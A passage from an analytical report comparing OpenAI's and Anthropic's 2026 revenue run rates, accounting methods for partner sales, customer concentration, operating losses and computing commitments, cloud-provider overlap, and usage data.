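| Both only what they keep | About $15.7 billion | $10.0 billion | About $66 billion | $50 billion |

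At the end of September, Anthropic's run rate was about 42% higher than OpenAI's by the companies' own methods. The lead almost disappears if both count partner sales in full, because that adds $20 billion to OpenAI's figure. If both count only what they keep from those sales, the lead is still about 31%, because that takes only about $5 billion off Anthropic's figure.

The better correction depends on the question. Full counting suits a comparison of market share because it shows how much customers spend on each company's models. Counting only what the companies keep shows how much money they have for computing, research and staff.

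If revenue were counted in full, Anthropic's run rate would also have overtaken OpenAI's later, probably in May. But Anthropic would still have been ahead in second-quarter revenue, with about $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $9.4 billion.

These corrections are rough. OpenAI has not published its partner sales, and they may have been a smaller part of its business in the spring than in September. The estimate of Anthropic's fees covers 2025 and leaves out Microsoft, which also sells Anthropic's models. The company may also have negotiated different fees as its sales grew.

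OpenAI and Anthropic have argued about how to count revenue. According to 龙, Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that its method follows accounting rules because it is the main party to these sales. OpenAI's estimate was about right for the run rate, since 8% of $47 billion is $3.8 billion. But the same difference in method lowers OpenAI's figure by far more.

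### June to July, and the months around it

Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying what customers paid for usage over the latest 28 days by 13, then adding one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. July's extra day may raise OpenAI's run rate, but it doesn't raise the usage part of Anthropic's, which always covers 28 days. A short burst of spending can inflate either company's run rate.

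Usage made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, so such bursts can affect most of its run rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) adds that the figure comes from internal data that nobody outside the company has verified.

Anthropic has not published a run rate for June, so its growth can't be compared exactly with OpenAI's 32%. The nearest figures are $47 billion for late May and Sacra's estimate of $65 billion for July. In early June, Anthropic told investors only to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July.

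The higher figure fits Anthropic's accounts much better. If the run rate had been just over $50 billion at the end of July and $71 billion two months later, third-quarter revenue would have been about $14 billion, not $17 billion. A July run rate of $65 billion gives about $16.5 billion.

| Period in 2026 | OpenAI's growth per month | OpenAI's run rate, added per month | Anthropic's growth per month | Anthropic's run rate, added per month |
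|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half (to late May for Anthropic) | About 7% | $1.6 billion | About 39% | $7.6 billion |
| July (late May to July for Anthropic) | 20% | $5.9 billion | About 18% | $9 billion |
| August and September | About 18% | $7 billion | About 5% | $3 billion |
| October (October and November for OpenAI) | About zero | About zero | About 14% | $10 billion |

OpenAI's enterprise business grew 32% in July, which is slower than the average of 39% a month that Anthropic's whole business sustained for about five months (first row).

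By July, the growth rates had moved in OpenAI's favour. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put enterprise customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in early June. If Anthropic's enterprise revenue grew at the same rate as its total, it was growing about 18% a month when OpenAI's grew 32%. But OpenAI's enterprise run rate was about $13 billion in June, roughly a third of Anthropic's in late May, so the 32% growth added about $4.3 billion to it, while Anthropic added an average of about $7 billion a month.

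Even that gap may come from accounting. If all of OpenAI's partner sales are to enterprise customers, counting them in full would have raised its enterprise run rate in September by about 73%. Raising July's increase by the same percentage gives about $7.4 billion, close to Anthropic's figure. OpenAI's enterprise business may therefore have added as much customer spending as Anthropic's in July.

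#### Why the two moved in opposite directions

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI. He mentioned the poor reception of several Claude Opus models, customers' concerns about how Anthropic's Fable model handles their data, and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra came out only in September, so GPT-5.6 is a better explanation for Anthropic's struggles in July and August.

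Some people also attribute Anthropic's slowdown to a seasonal dip in usage. This might explain part of it, but OpenAI's revenue grew quickly in the same months. New models and lower prices could have drawn spending to OpenAI that would otherwise have gone to Anthropic. But Anthropic's revenue did not fall, so most of OpenAI's new revenue can't have come from customers leaving Anthropic.

Anthropic's run rate rose from about $71 billion in September, by Ehsan's calculation, to $81 billion in October, while OpenAI's stayed at about $50 billion. A general fall in demand for AI therefore probably doesn't explain OpenAI's autumn plateau. Problems with its own models, or with how it sells them, are more likely causes.

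If OpenAI's partner sales also stayed flat, Anthropic's lead with partner sales counted in full would have grown from about 1% at the end of September to about 16% a month later. One good month doesn't show that Anthropic has returned to its spring growth, and the company warns in its prospectus that its run-rate growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

### Who Anthropic's customers are

Anthropic's prospectus gives customer figures that OpenAI has not published in the same form. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, up from more than 950 a year earlier. According to Sacra, they provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other roughly 40 million customers spent an average of about $230.

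Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers who were paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting any who left. If that rate applies to the third quarter, existing customers' spending rose from $1.4 billion to about $12.4 billion, almost three-quarters of the quarter's revenue. OpenAI's growth in July also seems to have come largely from existing customers using more.

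The retention figure also shows that estimates by outsiders can be far off. In June, PitchBook had conservatively estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

A few large customers can noticeably affect growth. Anthropic's top five customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months and about 21% in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). In 2025, two customers each provided 12%. Most large customers have no long-term contract, so they can cut their spending quickly.

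Anthropic's five largest customers each accounted for about 4% of its third-quarter revenue on average. If a customer of that size moved all its work to OpenAI at the same prices, OpenAI's annual run rate would rise by nearly $3 billion, or about 6%. An outsider who saw only OpenAI's growth that month might mistake this for a broad increase in demand.

Customers can also leave when a model company starts competing with them. Sacra describes a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic introduced Claude for Legal. OpenAI runs the same risk with its industry products. For example, a software company that uses OpenAI's models to serve banks now competes with ChatGPT for Financial Services.

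Anthropic may also lose revenue from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It estimated that these customers accounted for 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months.

### Which company's growth costs more?

Since the method of counting partner sales doesn't affect profit, the two companies' losses are easier to compare than their revenue.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
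|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of $2.5 billion |
| Operating result including share-based pay | Loss of about $13.5 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |
| Additional adjusted costs for each extra dollar of revenue since the second quarter | $1.24 | About $0.95 |

Both adjusted results leave out share-based pay. Anthropic's also leaves out $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit in the third quarter even after counting share-based pay.

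Faster growth hasn't made Anthropic much more profitable. Its adjusted operating margin (last row) fell from 19% to 15% because it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than reserving it years ahead. A company whose sales outgrow its supply of computing must either pay those prices or turn customers away. Anthropic expects to replace the expensive computing with cheaper long-term capacity, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

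Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 was more than $8 billion, or about $1.75 for each dollar of revenue. That was worse than OpenAI's loss of $1.35 per dollar in the third quarter of 2026, but by that quarter Anthropic was losing only about three cents per dollar. This supports Friar's argument that heavy spending can come before profitable growth. It doesn't show that OpenAI's losses will shrink in the same way, because OpenAI also pays to serve many more free users.

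Anthropic's net losses look far worse than its operating results. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, including $94 billion of similar charges. The charges arose largely because Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares. When the shares became more valuable, the amount Anthropic owed the noteholders increased, but it didn't spend that money.

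Anthropic's future commitments are a more serious concern. By November, it had agreed to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. About $70.7 billion is due in the year after September, equal to 87% of October's run rate. If sales fell sharply, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of that capacity.

### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

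Google's cloud revenue grew 103% in the third quarter from a year earlier, according to Ehsan. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, grew 39% to $45.98 billion. OpenAI grew faster than both, by almost 200%, but AWS added about $12.9 billion of quarterly revenue, more than OpenAI's entire revenue for the quarter. Anthropic added even more, about $15.6 billion.

Neither cloud figure measures only sales of AI models. Cloud companies also rent out storage, databases and ordinary computers, so a retailer that moves its inventory records to Google's cloud adds to Google's growth without using an AI model. Google also earns money from AI outside the cloud business, for example when its Gemini models make search more useful to advertisers.

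The companies' revenues also overlap. Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through Google's cloud. Anthropic records $100 and gives Google about $16. If Anthropic also pays Google $40 for the computing used to answer the customer's requests, Google earns about $56 from the same purchase. Adding the two companies' revenues would give about $156 of sales, although the customer spent only $100.

The overlap may be large. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If half of that went to Amazon, it would be about 11% of AWS's revenue, though Amazon doesn't disclose the figure. Google and Amazon are also major investors in Anthropic, so some of the cloud revenue they earn from it comes from money they supplied.

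Microsoft has similar links with OpenAI. It sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, offers OpenAI's through its Azure cloud service, uses them in its office assistant, and rents computing to OpenAI. Faster growth at Azure could mean that businesses were buying more OpenAI models, Anthropic models or ordinary cloud services, and some of it would be OpenAI's own spending. A useful comparison would need Microsoft's AI revenue split into sales of its own models, sales of other companies' models, and computing rented to AI companies.

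### Chinese open-weight models

Revenue is a poor measure of the effect of Chinese open-weight models, because most of the money they generate may go to other companies. Cursor, a coding company that OpenAI cited as a customer in April, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Sacra. When a programmer pays to use Composer, the money goes to Cursor, though Cursor may owe Moonshot a fee under the licence. OpenAI could therefore lose work to Moonshot's model without Moonshot's revenue rising by the same amount.

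American hosting companies also sell access to these models. Fireworks, for example, offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and promises not to keep customers' data. This removes one of the main reasons a bank or drug company might reject a Chinese model.

The effect may already be visible in Anthropic's accounts. Nolan reported that contractual discounts and price reductions on new models lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and suggested that competitors' price cuts may have been behind them. With the same usage but without those reductions, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%. The prospectus doesn't show how much of the pressure came from Chinese models and how much from OpenAI, which also cut its prices that summer.

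### What usage data add

Figures on usage come from different sources than the companies' accounts, but each measures something narrower than business adoption.

OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models, ranks those models by how many tokens they process. According to Sacra, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third in the week to 18 August and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. This fits Friar's claim that Luna's usage rose strongly after the price cut, but OpenRouter cautions that its token counts don't correspond directly to users or spending.

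Luna costs $1.20 per million output tokens and Opus 5.5 costs $20, so Luna would need to produce nearly 17 times as many output tokens to bring in the same revenue. OpenRouter's users are also probably more willing than most to switch models for a lower price, since one purpose of the service is to make switching easy. Its ranking doesn't include large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or through Amazon.

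Consumer forecasts have the opposite bias, toward OpenAI. The research firm Emarketer expected 36.6% of American internet users to use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% to use Gemini and 5.4% to use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter despite its much smaller audience, so a model's number of users is a poor indicator of what businesses spend on it.

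Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, when ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. The ChatGPT figure is more impressive because a weekly count leaves out most people who open an app only once a month. Both figures combine people who use the apps for work with those who don't.

Large business deals can also overstate adoption. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, but many of them may not use it, as BBVA's experience with ChatGPT suggests. Many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new model comes out, so a survey that asks only whether a company uses a supplier would miss most of what matters for revenue. Invoices from a large sample of companies would be more useful because they would show how much each company spends with each supplier and when it switches.

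The growth rates below cover different periods and businesses, so they need the qualifications in the last column.

| Company | Measure | Period | Growth | Source | How comparable is it with the 32%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Enterprise run rate | June to July 2026 | 32% | Hu | This is the figure itself |
| OpenAI | Total run rate | June to July 2026 | 20% | Hu | Includes consumers |
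| Anthropic | Total run rate | Late May to July 2026 | About 18% a month | Futurum Group and Sacra | Closest match, but includes consumers and relies on an estimate for July |
| Anthropic | Total run rate | October 2026 | About 14% | Ehsan | Similar measure, but three months later |
| OpenAI | Total revenue | Third quarter, on the second | Nearly 50% | The Straits Times | Quarterly; counts some partner sales net |
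| Anthropic | Total revenue | Third quarter, on the second | 47% | Nolan | Quarterly; counts partner sales in full |
| OpenAI | Total revenue | Third quarter, on a year earlier | Almost 200% | The Straits Times | Annual; includes consumers |
| Anthropic | Total revenue | Third quarter, on a year earlier | About 1,130% | Ehsan | Annual; started from a much smaller base |
| Google | Cloud revenue | Third quarter, on a year earlier | 103% | Ehsan | Poor; includes other cloud services and Anthropic's spending |
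| Amazon | Cloud revenue | Third quarter, on a year earlier | 39% | Ehsan | Poor, for the same reasons |
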